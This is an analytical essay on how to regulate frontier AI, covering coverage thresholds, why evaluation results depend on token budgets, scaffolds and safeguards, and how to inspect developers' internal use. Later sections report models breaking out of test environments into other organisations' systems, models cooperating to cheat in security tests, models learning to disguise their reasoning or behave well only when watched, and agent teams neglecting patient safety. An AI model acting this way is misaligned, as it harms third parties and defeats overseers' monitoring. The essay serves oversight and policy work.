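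Defenders can also answer the complaint that a threshold becomes outdated by giving someone the power to change it. The European Commission can revise its threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, but has been slow to do so. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from early 2026 listed the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

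California's arrangement is weaker because only the legislature can change the definition of a covered developer. A draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust it by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Drafters in other states could use the same criteria.

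Bullock and colleagues warn that US courts no longer defer to federal agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and that courts expect Congress to clearly authorize agency decisions of major importance. Congress would therefore do well to state explicitly that the regulator may change the threshold. Anthropic suggests reviewing it at least once a year, and ARI suggests reviewing it on a fixed cycle.

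Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that even a regularly updated threshold will be a poor proxy if progress comes mostly from sources other than training compute. They are probably right if the aim is to decide which models are dangerous, but a rough proxy may be good enough if it is used only to decide which companies a regulator should look at more closely.

Both Anthropic and ARI expect a test of capabilities to supplement or replace compute eventually. Such a test would measure something closer to the danger, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it could discourage developers from testing their own models, since a worrying result would bring them under the law. The incentive to avoid testing is much weaker if another trigger already requires the company to run the tests. A capability threshold therefore makes more sense as a way to add duties for developers who are already covered than as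 the only way to decide who is covered.

### The case against measuring the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base coverage on the company rather than the model, mainly because legislators can follow a company's finances more easily than its training methods, and because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the list of models. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups.

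But drafters still have to choose which money to count. A revenue test can miss a new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and trained a very capable model but has nothing to sell yet. It also lags behind a company's growth. A company with $200 million of revenue in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028 would not become "large" under the state laws until January 2029. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test avoids both problems because it counts spending, including planned spending for the current year.

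A spending test also has counting problems. A company like Google would have to separate its research on general-purpose AI from its other research, and decide how to divide the cost of chips used for both training and serving customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss these problems much less than the problems of counting operations. The spending problems may matter less in practice, since the largest developers spend far more than $1 billion.

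A company could also try to escape by dividing itself. Suppose a group with $1.2 billion of AI research splits it equally among three subsidiaries. Each spends $400 million, and none reaches the $1 billion line. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several legal doctrines that could defeat the manoeuvre:

- In company law, courts can "pierce the veil" and hold owners responsible for a company that they have used as a shell.
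- In bankruptcy, courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- In labour law, the integrated enterprise test treats companies that are separate only on paper as one employer.
- Banking regulation has tests for common control. A company that holds 25 percent of a bank's voting shares, for instance, generally counts as controlling it.

They also think that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham division would be obvious.

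Dealing with the problem in the definition is simpler than relying on a court afterwards. All three state laws combine a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, meaning any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. New York's amending bill also requires a privately held large developer to name everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, which would help officials find hidden connections. Neither Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text nor the scope provisions in Anthropic's proposal include a clause on affiliates. A legislature that adopted either should add one.

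A clause that counts affiliates' revenue may not be enough, because a corporate group can also divide the training among its companies. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model. If one subsidiary pretrained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a sister company added 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the model would exceed the threshold, but each company could argue that it had not. The New York bill and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so an enforcer could add the two companies' computation together. SB 53's definitions include no such provision.

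A laboratory can also depend on a company that does not control it. For example, a cloud company that owns a fifth of a laboratory and supplies all its computers may not control it, and its revenue would then not count towards the laboratory's $500 million threshold.

Lawyers know how to handle corporate structure. Cheap but dangerous models are a harder problem, because a firm-based trigger leaves out small companies by design. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that legislators could write a second firm-based regime for smaller firms if a manageable number of them produced a particular kind of dangerous model. If such models spread more widely, governments might consider restricting who may possess them, but Ball and Ramakrishnan worry about personal liberty and doubt that the restrictions would work without close international cooperation.

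A lower compute threshold for models trained on specific kinds of data could help in some cases. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its general reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, but used 10^23, a thousandth of that, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The lower threshold would cover a specialised biology model, but not a small general-purpose model that had learned dangerous biology from ordinary text.

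Any trigger that depends on money is hard to apply to foreign developers. The same research costs less in a country with lower salaries, so a laboratory there can do it and stay below the threshold. Regulators may also be unable to check the accounts of a private company abroad. The state laws apply to foreign companies on paper. Crowell & Moring read them as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, whether or not the states could enforce a penalty.

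### Four invented developers

Four fictional companies illustrate the effect of these choices. Each pays $1 for every 10^18 computing operations. The giant sells many products besides AI. The lean lab gets strong results from modest training runs. The distiller makes small models that imitate the giant's best one. The open-weight lab is based abroad and lets anyone download its models.

| | Giant | Lean lab | Distiller | Open-weight lab |
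|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run (operations) | 5 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Cost of that run | $500 million | $60 million | $6 million | $200 million |
| All training in the past year | $3 billion | $120 million | $20 million | $250 million |
| Annual revenue | $200 billion ($20 billion from AI) | $600 million (all from AI) | $50 million (all from AI) | $90 million (all from AI) |
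| Annual AI research and development | $15 billion | $400 million | $80 million | $600 million |

Each trigger gives the following results.

| Trigger | Giant | Lean lab | Distiller | Open-weight lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version: over 10^26 operations and a run costing over $100 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California, New York and Illinois: over 10^26 operations; "large" if revenue is over $500 million | Covered as large | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, but not as large |
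| EU: presumption above 10^25 operations | Covered | Covered | Uncertain | Covered |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: over $1 billion of AI research and development | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Anthropic: over 10^25 operations, and over $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion of AI research and development | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| ARI: at least 10^26 operations and $100 million of training in the past year | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

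Every trigger covers the giant, so the choice of trigger matters mainly for the other three developers. Anthropic's proposal covers the lean lab, which has a successful product. It has a lower compute threshold than ARI's blueprint, but it leaves out the open-weight lab, which has trained a much larger model than the lean lab and earns little from it. ARI's blueprint covers the open-weight lab and leaves out the lean lab. A legislator who worries most about models that can't be recalled after release should prefer ARI's result here, since a developer's low revenue doesn't limit what people can do with downloaded weights.

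The state laws have two tiers. The open-weight lab is a frontier developer and owes the lighter duties, but it does not owe the heavier ones until its revenue grows. Drafters could include the lean lab by extending the lower tier to 10^25 operations, which would add fairly little burden if the duties in that tier remained light.

The distiller's position in the EU is uncertain because of how the Commission counts compute. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines include the original model's compute in the test for whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. If the Commission does the same for the 10^25 presumption, the giant's 5 × 10^26 operations would put the distiller's small model far above the threshold.

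The result could be different if the distiller fine-tuned a copy of the giant's model instead, and it could depend on what the giant discloses. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, as a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A third of the giant's total is about 1.7 × 10^26, far more than the 6 × 10^24 the distiller has used. But if the distiller cannot find out or estimate the giant's total, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, which the distiller exceeds.

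None of the American triggers covers the distiller. Even New York's original clause on distilled models would not have made the distiller a "large developer", because it had spent far less than $100 million. A compute threshold low enough to include it, such as 5 × 10^24, would also include many companies whose models pose no unusual danger. The EU's power to designate individual models suits this case better, as long as someone outside the company tests small models often enough to notice the dangerous ones.

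## Testing a model whose abilities depend on more than its weights

If a law requires approval of each covered model, someone has to define what the approval covers. Every pharmacy sells the same tablet of a drug, but an AI model can be deployed in different ways without any change to its weights. One customer may ask it a single question, while another gives it a web browser and a programming environment and lets it work for two days. The developer may also filter one customer's requests more strictly than the other's.

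Ball and Ramakrishnan call the model a "leaky abstraction" for the risks of frontier AI, a simplification that leaves out important details. They write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se", because safety usually depends on the systems and processes around the model. Measurements from 2026 give some idea of how much these systems and processes matter.

### Inference compute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates each model's "time horizon" on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. One recent model's horizon was about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about four hours with 50 million. For the best models, the same increase raised the estimate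 from roughly two hours to 14. If a law barred models with a horizon above three hours, the tester's choice of token budget alone could determine whether a model passed.

As a test's token budget shrinks, the longest tasks are the first that a model can no longer show it can do. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into "The Last Ones", one of AISI's simulated company networks, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

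How much a larger token budget raises scores varies greatly by subject. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports results for six models on five benchmarks, all run in the same scaffold. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic fields, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points. But nearly doubling an already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, added only 0.3 points, and scores on a medical benchmark also barely changed. The gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models, so a tester can't add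 a standard correction to a low-budget score.

Test results also depend on whether the model gets feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points when models were told whether they were right and by 9.3 points when they were not. A hacker can often see whether an attempt has worked, so a test that gives the model one try and no feedback is likely to underestimate how dangerous it is.

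METR (2026), a research group that measures the abilities of AI agents, suggests that a plain score is good enough where extra spending makes little difference. Where it makes a large difference, the measure has to account for it. For hacking, that means publishing a curve of scores at different budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at the 50-million-token limit.

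### Scaffolds and tools

Researchers noticed years ago that cheap additions could make a finished model much more capable. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues, whom Ball and Ramakrishnan cite, reviewed tools, prompting methods, scaffolds and similar improvements in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*. They estimated that most of these raised benchmark scores more than training with five times as much compute would have.

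Scaffolds still make a large difference to how recent models perform. *Harness Effect* (Donahue, 2026) compared 64 pairs of results in which the same model took the same benchmark in two scaffolds. The median gap was about 16 percentage points and the largest was 48.

Vaughan (2026) describes Claw-SWE-Bench, a test made up of 350 real software problems. Changing the scaffold around one model, Qwen 3.6-flash, moved its score by up to 27.4 points, almost as much as changing the model within one scaffold, which moved the score by up to 29.4. GLM 5.1 solved 19.1 percent of the problems with a minimal connection to the agent software OpenClaw and 73.4 percent with the full one. That gap probably reflects how poor the minimal connection was, but an evaluator in a hurry could easily use a similarly poor one.

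Some comparisons find much smaller differences between scaffolds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of the differences could have been chance. But tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. With a tight token limit, the least efficient scaffold might have failed on tasks that it solved without one. A certificate therefore has to state both the scaffold and the token limit.

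The right scaffold also depends on the purpose of the test. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, runs every model in the same simple command-line scaffold, which is a fair way to rank models. A safety regulator needs to know how much a determined user could get out of a model, so it should test each model with the best scaffold available for it.

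### Several models working together

Developers now run agents in very large groups. Virani (2026) recounts in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* that in September 2026 OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the mathematics of fluids, and had an answer 88 hours later. That is up to 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for a single agent. Testing one agent for an afternoon would be a poor guide to what such a group can do.

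A group of agents can also behave less safely than its members would alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The stated goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

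The agents could not both catch 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost within $1,000. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost to at least $1,445. Staying within $1,000 meant treating no more than 14 people, and so missing at least half of the cases. The experiment measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

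With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with the weaker Sonnet 4.6. On another task, though, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that an operator can't use tests of a single agent to forecast how a team will behave.

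The researchers traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer worked on its own module. The agents often didn't check whether the assembled program was safe, or treated a problem as someone else's. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was having the manager write a safety specification and giving one agent the authority to fix problems anywhere in the program. All the models came from one company, and the task forced a conflict that many real jobs don't contain, so the numbers may not carry over to other settings. Still, the result means that approval based on tests of one agent cannot simply be extended to a team, even when every member runs on the approved model.

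In 2025, Jones and colleagues showed that an attacker could combine two individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that neither could reliably do alone. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning that some models are dangerous only in combination.

### Safeguards and access

A developer can make a hosted model safer to offer without removing its dangerous ability. OpenAI reports that in tests using jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is also more capable at hacking than Sol. Whether it is more dangerous depends on whether the regulator assesses the safeguards along with the model.

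A refusal rate also means little without an estimate of how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that watches its users may close the account before the tenth. OpenAI says it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk and monitors them more closely. Two people using the same weights can therefore get different behaviour, so an approval that relies on these controls has to describe which controls apply to which users.

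Most of these options are unavailable for open-weight models. Developers can instead try to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this safeguard was effective in open-weight models of proteins but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". A regulator should probably assess an open-weight model as if it had no safeguards.

### The conditions behind one test result

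Results from AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, depend on many conditions that a reader needs to know. The test is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

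*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions from AISI's technical report. The table gives the main ones and the likely effect of changing each.

| Condition | In AISI's test | If it were different |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's safeguards | Off | The public version might refuse the work |
| Defenders | Automated protection, but no person or AI responding to alarms | Defenders might stop an attack that takes many hours |
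| Starting access | Better than AISI intended, because of a setup error | The models might take longer or fail |
| Median cost and time | $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra; $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra | A larger budget might improve the results |
| Outside help | None | A better scaffold or a human guide might improve the results |

The first three conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-defended company with the public version of the model. The last two may have kept the models from performing at their best. A tester can't calculate how far these effects offset each other, so a single verdict of "passed" or "failed" would be misleading. The network was also small and had no real users. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which many legislators care about most.

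Even the model's name may be too vague to identify what a regulator has approved. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 3 runs out of 10. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later checkpoint, or saved version, with the same name completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. But the later checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, so the regulator would need to know which checkpoint it had approved.

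### A certificate overtaken by a new scaffold

Suppose a law bars the release of any model that can solve more than 30 of 100 difficult hacking tasks. An evaluator tests a new model in a plain scaffold, with a budget of 10 million tokens per task. It solves 22, and the regulator approves it. Three months later a volunteer publishes a better scaffold, and the model now solves 38 on the same budget, although the developer has changed nothing. The 16-point increase matches the median gap in Donahue's comparison.

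If the certificate said that the model could solve no more than 30 of the tasks, it is now wrong. If it said that the model solved 22 in the original scaffold, it is still right, but it is of little use to anyone who wants to know whether the model is safe to have on the market. To be both accurate and useful, it would have had to specify:

- the exact checkpoint;
- the scaffold and its version, the tools it provided, and the number and arrangement of agents;
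- the tokens and attempts allowed per task, and whether the model learned if an attempt had worked;
- the safeguards in force and the groups of users who could avoid them;
- the range of other set-ups that the approval was meant to cover, with the evidence for extending it to them;
- the discoveries that would reopen the approval, such as a scaffold that raised the score above 30.

The developer of a hosted model can control some of this. It can fix the checkpoint, keep the safeguards on and limit each account's usage, though a customer can split a large job among several accounts. It has much less control over the scaffold, which customers often run on their own computers. A developer that has released open weights controls none of it, so the approval would need to cover any scaffold a competent user might build.

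### What better testing can achieve

Defenders of model approval can reply that evaluators should give models larger test budgets and leave a safety margin. Large budgets are affordable, at least for tests of hacking. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most $57,500, a trivial amount for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

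AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model has stopped succeeding at harder tasks as its budget grows, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. A regulator can have more confidence in a score that has levelled off, while a score that is still rising with budget is only a lower bound. Even a score that has levelled off may improve with a different scaffold, and larger budgets become ordinary as tokens get cheaper.

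Margins are harder to set. In the invented case, a margin of 16 points would have lowered the limit from 30 tasks to 14, and the model would have failed at once. But half of Donahue's pairs differed by about that much or more, and the largest gap, 48 points, is bigger than the original limit. Testing in several good scaffolds and counting the best result would reduce the margin needed, but a regulator that wanted to be nearly certain of safety would still have to reject many models that were probably safe.

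A better argument for concentrating on the model is that weights are the hardest part to replace. A skilled programmer can write a scaffold in days, but very few organisations can train a frontier model. New weights can also bring abilities that evaluators couldn't get from the old ones. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same challenges. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on the easy ones and from 17 to 39 percent on the hard ones.

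This advantage doesn't last long, though. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Holding back a dangerous set of weights may therefore give defenders several valuable months. The argument supports testing every new frontier model thoroughly, but not treating a pass as a lasting guarantee about everything people might build with the model.

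### Rules for the people who deploy AI

If a model's abilities depend so much on how people set it up, perhaps the rules should apply to those people. Supporters of use-based regulation could cite the sepsis experiment. A hospital that built such a system would know how many agents it used, what each one did and which patients it served. The model's developer might know none of this, and could hardly test every arrangement in advance. The hospital could also run the finished system on old patient records to see how many cases it missed.

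Nicholas Caputo notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's AI Act already has separate rules for particular applications, such as critical infrastructure and access to education, and that these also apply when the application uses a frontier model. He sees a weakness in the Act's special rules for the most capable AI because they refer to "models" when systems and agents may be becoming more important sources of risk.

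Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubt that users can deal with dangers that arise in training still applies. If an AI system might blackmail or defraud the business that uses it, making that business responsible for preventing this achieves little. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that legislators can list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology in advance, because some don't exist yet.

They also object to the compliance burden. They think Texas's HB 1709 might have required an employer to complete an impact assessment even for using a language model to help draft a job description. They expect such paperwork to push decisions about AI up to senior managers and so limit who can experiment with it. The researcher Jeffrey Ding has argued that societies benefit most from a new general-purpose technology if many people can experiment with it.

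The complaint about cost is convincing against a law as broad as the Texas bill, but much weaker against a narrow rule for a few high-stakes uses. A legislature could require hospitals to test the whole of any AI system that decides on treatment, and to make someone responsible for the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that some use-based rules may be justified. The objection about training is harder to answer, because a hospital's tests would probably not reveal a model that had learned to behave well only when watched.

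Use-based rules also do little about deliberate misuse. Hacking is already a crime, and a criminal who uses a team of agents to attack a company's network will not comply with a rule requiring an impact assessment. The developer can test for that hacking ability before release and, if it hosts the model, limit who can use it. A legislature worried about both hospitals' use of models and hacking therefore needs to impose duties on deployers as well as developers.

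## Inspecting the developer

A regulator can find dangerous abilities by testing a model, but has to examine the company to learn whether a foreign government has copied the training methods behind the model, which employees can download its weights, and what the company has used it for since training ended.

### Risks outside any single model

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a legislature would struggle to describe the most dangerous training algorithms in advance, and might give secrets away by trying. This makes it hard to protect those algorithms from theft by regulating them directly. An inspector can instead ask how the company decides which research results are sensitive and who can read them, which doesn't require a description of the algorithms.

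Employees are a related risk. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a company's internal models help a malicious insider do more damage and are also worth stealing. Some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters, so a test of the public version is a poor guide to what those employees could do.

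Mistakes can also spread from one model to others. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that unknowingly uses a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from the company's, to build its successors or to watch for insider threats. There might then be reason to suspect each successor, even if its own test results looked fine.

A mistake in training can make later tests less reliable. Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained models this way, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it was unsure how much the incident with Mythos Preview had changed that model's reasoning. An evaluator would need the company's training records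 to know how far to trust what the model wrote.

### Use inside the company

Internal deployment is a problem for any law modelled on product approval, because such laws treat a model as unused until its release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors too. A law that applied only at launch might then never cover a company's best model.

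Internal models can also do things that customers' models cannot. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that a company may let an internal model read its private code, change experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems. If an AI system can alter software that other systems depend on, checking its inputs and outputs will not reveal the combined risk.

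Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the laws and bills of 2025. Some do not make clear whether internal use counts as deployment. Most rely on occasional assessments, although companies change their internal systems continuously. Regulators also have no independent way to find out which internal systems exist, because these systems don't lead to the complaints, news stories and outside research that public products do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would have let officials demand code and weights, but they would have needed to know which company to ask, and the bill's penalties applied only to external release.

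A trigger based on the company solves part of this problem. If a developer is covered because of its spending or its earlier models, inspectors can visit whether or not it has announced anything.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). At least one of the models in OpenAI's case was unreleased. Arnold and Llerena stress in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that an uninvolved company was harmed before OpenAI had finished its internal testing. A rule about release could not have prevented that harm.

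Both developers were slow to notice what their models had done. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's disclosure. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Two of the three organisations had not detected anything. *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (The Washington Post, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff took weeks to notice that a group of models had begun cooperating to cheat in security tests.

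People disagree about what went wrong. The companies had switched off safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, told Xinhua that the episode showed why safeguards matter and was not a case of AI "going rogue on its own". Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London blamed the company for "failing to contain its own capability test". Anthropic traced its incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI's models got past the barriers themselves, so their abilities mattered more than in Anthropic's incidents.

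Both kinds of failure involve things an inspector could check, such as whether the test environment was sealed and whether anyone was reading the logs. But an inspector who visits once a year could easily miss a setting that somebody changed a week after the visit. The incidents are good evidence that harm can come before release, but weaker evidence that inspections would have stopped it.

Government testers can have the same trouble. The UK's AISI tested seven models, deliberately giving some of them internet access, and recorded 19 actions that clearly went beyond the limits of the tests. It found no evidence of real-world harm. A law that requires more testing of dangerous abilities should therefore also set rules for how testers, including those in government, contain the models.

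### What an inspector would ask for

An inspector could start with the company's own report on the risks of internal use. Delaney and colleagues want it to be a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable. It would cover models that misbehave on their own and employees who misuse them. The company would discuss the means, motive and opportunity for each. The table gives some of the evidence they suggest.

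| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving model | Results on hard research and programming tasks; ability to hide its reasoning | Behaviour when it appears to be unobserved; records of cheating | Its permissions; how well monitoring stands up to attempts to defeat it |
| Malicious insider | How much more the internal model helps than public ones do | Staff vetting; security violations | Number of people with each level of access; logs; defences against manipulation of staff |

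Delaney and colleagues expect that arguments about means will weaken as models improve. They think motive will matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour. For now, inspectors can probably learn most from examining opportunity, since they can check permissions directly and try to get around the controls.

The guide calls for an updated report within 14 days if a new internal system undermines the previous safety case. It also calls for a quarterly report, in case many small changes add up. The company would put the details about insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing its defences would help someone trying to evade them. It would also have to give the best counterarguments to its own conclusions and explain any evidence it left out.

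One part of the guide deserves caution because its standard is whether internal use adds meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI, not whether the total risk is acceptable. If public models became very dangerous, a company could meet that standard with an internal model that was only slightly more dangerous.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming such reports beyond what the developer chooses to disclose. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic about a company racing to launch before a competitor. Giving outsiders access helps more than trusting the developer, and four developers did let METR assess their most capable internal models in 2026.

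Inspectors should next request incident records. After a containment failure, Arnold and Llerena would want to know how hard the barriers were to escape, how long staff took to notice, whether there had been earlier warnings, how soon the company told those affected, and what had to change before testing resumed. State reporting laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report its incident. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, a company could avoid reporting by assessing less.

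The inspector should find out who can overrule a decision to launch a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board as one possible requirement, and ARI proposes that each developer name an officer responsible for its safety framework. Holding such a post does not prove that the officer has any power, but minutes of past launch decisions would show whether the officer had ever objected and what happened next. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed a model's release by six weeks and limited employees' use of the model while strengthening the safeguards (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An inspector would want to know whether anyone could have insisted on the delay if Amodei had opposed it.

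ARI also proposes regular filings on how far a developer has automated its own AI research, modelled on the reports that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would file every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change. The filings would rely on figures that an examiner can audit, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people examine. They would be confidential, apart from public summaries about safety, evaluation and oversight. ARI would penalise knowingly false statements, but would not penalise a developer just for what it truthfully disclosed.

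Suppose AI agents make 40,000 changes to a developer's code in one quarter, and staff examine 2,000 of them, or 5 percent. In the next quarter the agents make 200,000 changes and staff still examine 2,000, now 1 percent. If ten changes in each quarter contain sabotage and staff choose at random, the chance that they examine at least one of the ten falls from about 40 percent to about 10 percent. The developer's written policy may not have changed, but two quarterly filings would make the decline obvious.

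### Management-based regulation

Legal scholars use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that make a company plan how to control its own risks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, say that such rules direct organisations to plan towards a public goal and leave them some freedom in how to reach it. They contrast these with technology-based rules, which prescribe a particular method or piece of equipment, and performance-based rules, which prescribe a result.

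Food safety is one of their case studies. A typical rule of this kind requires a food processor to identify the steps where contamination could occur, set limits for each step, such as a cooking temperature, and keep records. The inspector reviews the plan and checks whether the factory follows it, and doesn't have to test every can.

The approach makes most sense when officials cannot easily measure the risk and the company knows much more about its operations than they do. Officials could set a limit if they could measure the danger reliably, or require a specific precaution if one suited every company. Frontier AI currently meets both conditions for the approach fairly well, because test scores depend heavily on the set-up and developers' methods differ and change quickly. Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the approach to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* because they consider fixed regulatory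 barriers unrealistic for it.

Coglianese and Lazer conclude, however, that management-based regulation entangles government and business far more than other forms do, since regulators have to intervene at several stages and "good management" is ambiguous. A legislature that chose it for AI would need inspectors who understood training runs well enough to challenge a company's plan.

### Silicon Valley Bank

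Inspectors can also find serious problems and fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its long-term investments and depositors rushed to withdraw. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. Supervisors had known about many of the weaknesses but had not fully grasped how serious they were or made the bank fix them fast enough.

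The bank had also tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and supervision had not kept up. AI supervision could fall behind too, because a developer's abilities and internal uses can change much faster than a bank's balance sheet. An AI law could set a deadline for fixing each serious finding and say what happens if the company misses it. For example, a developer with an overdue finding about access to model weights might have to limit how many staff could use its newest model until it fixed the problem. The regulator could also report the number of overdue findings to the legislature, which would make the regulator's own delays visible.

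### Safety frameworks that companies can rewrite

An inspector who checks whether a company follows its own safety framework also faces the problem that the company can change the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation says each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments within two years.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks, saying it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its usage policies.

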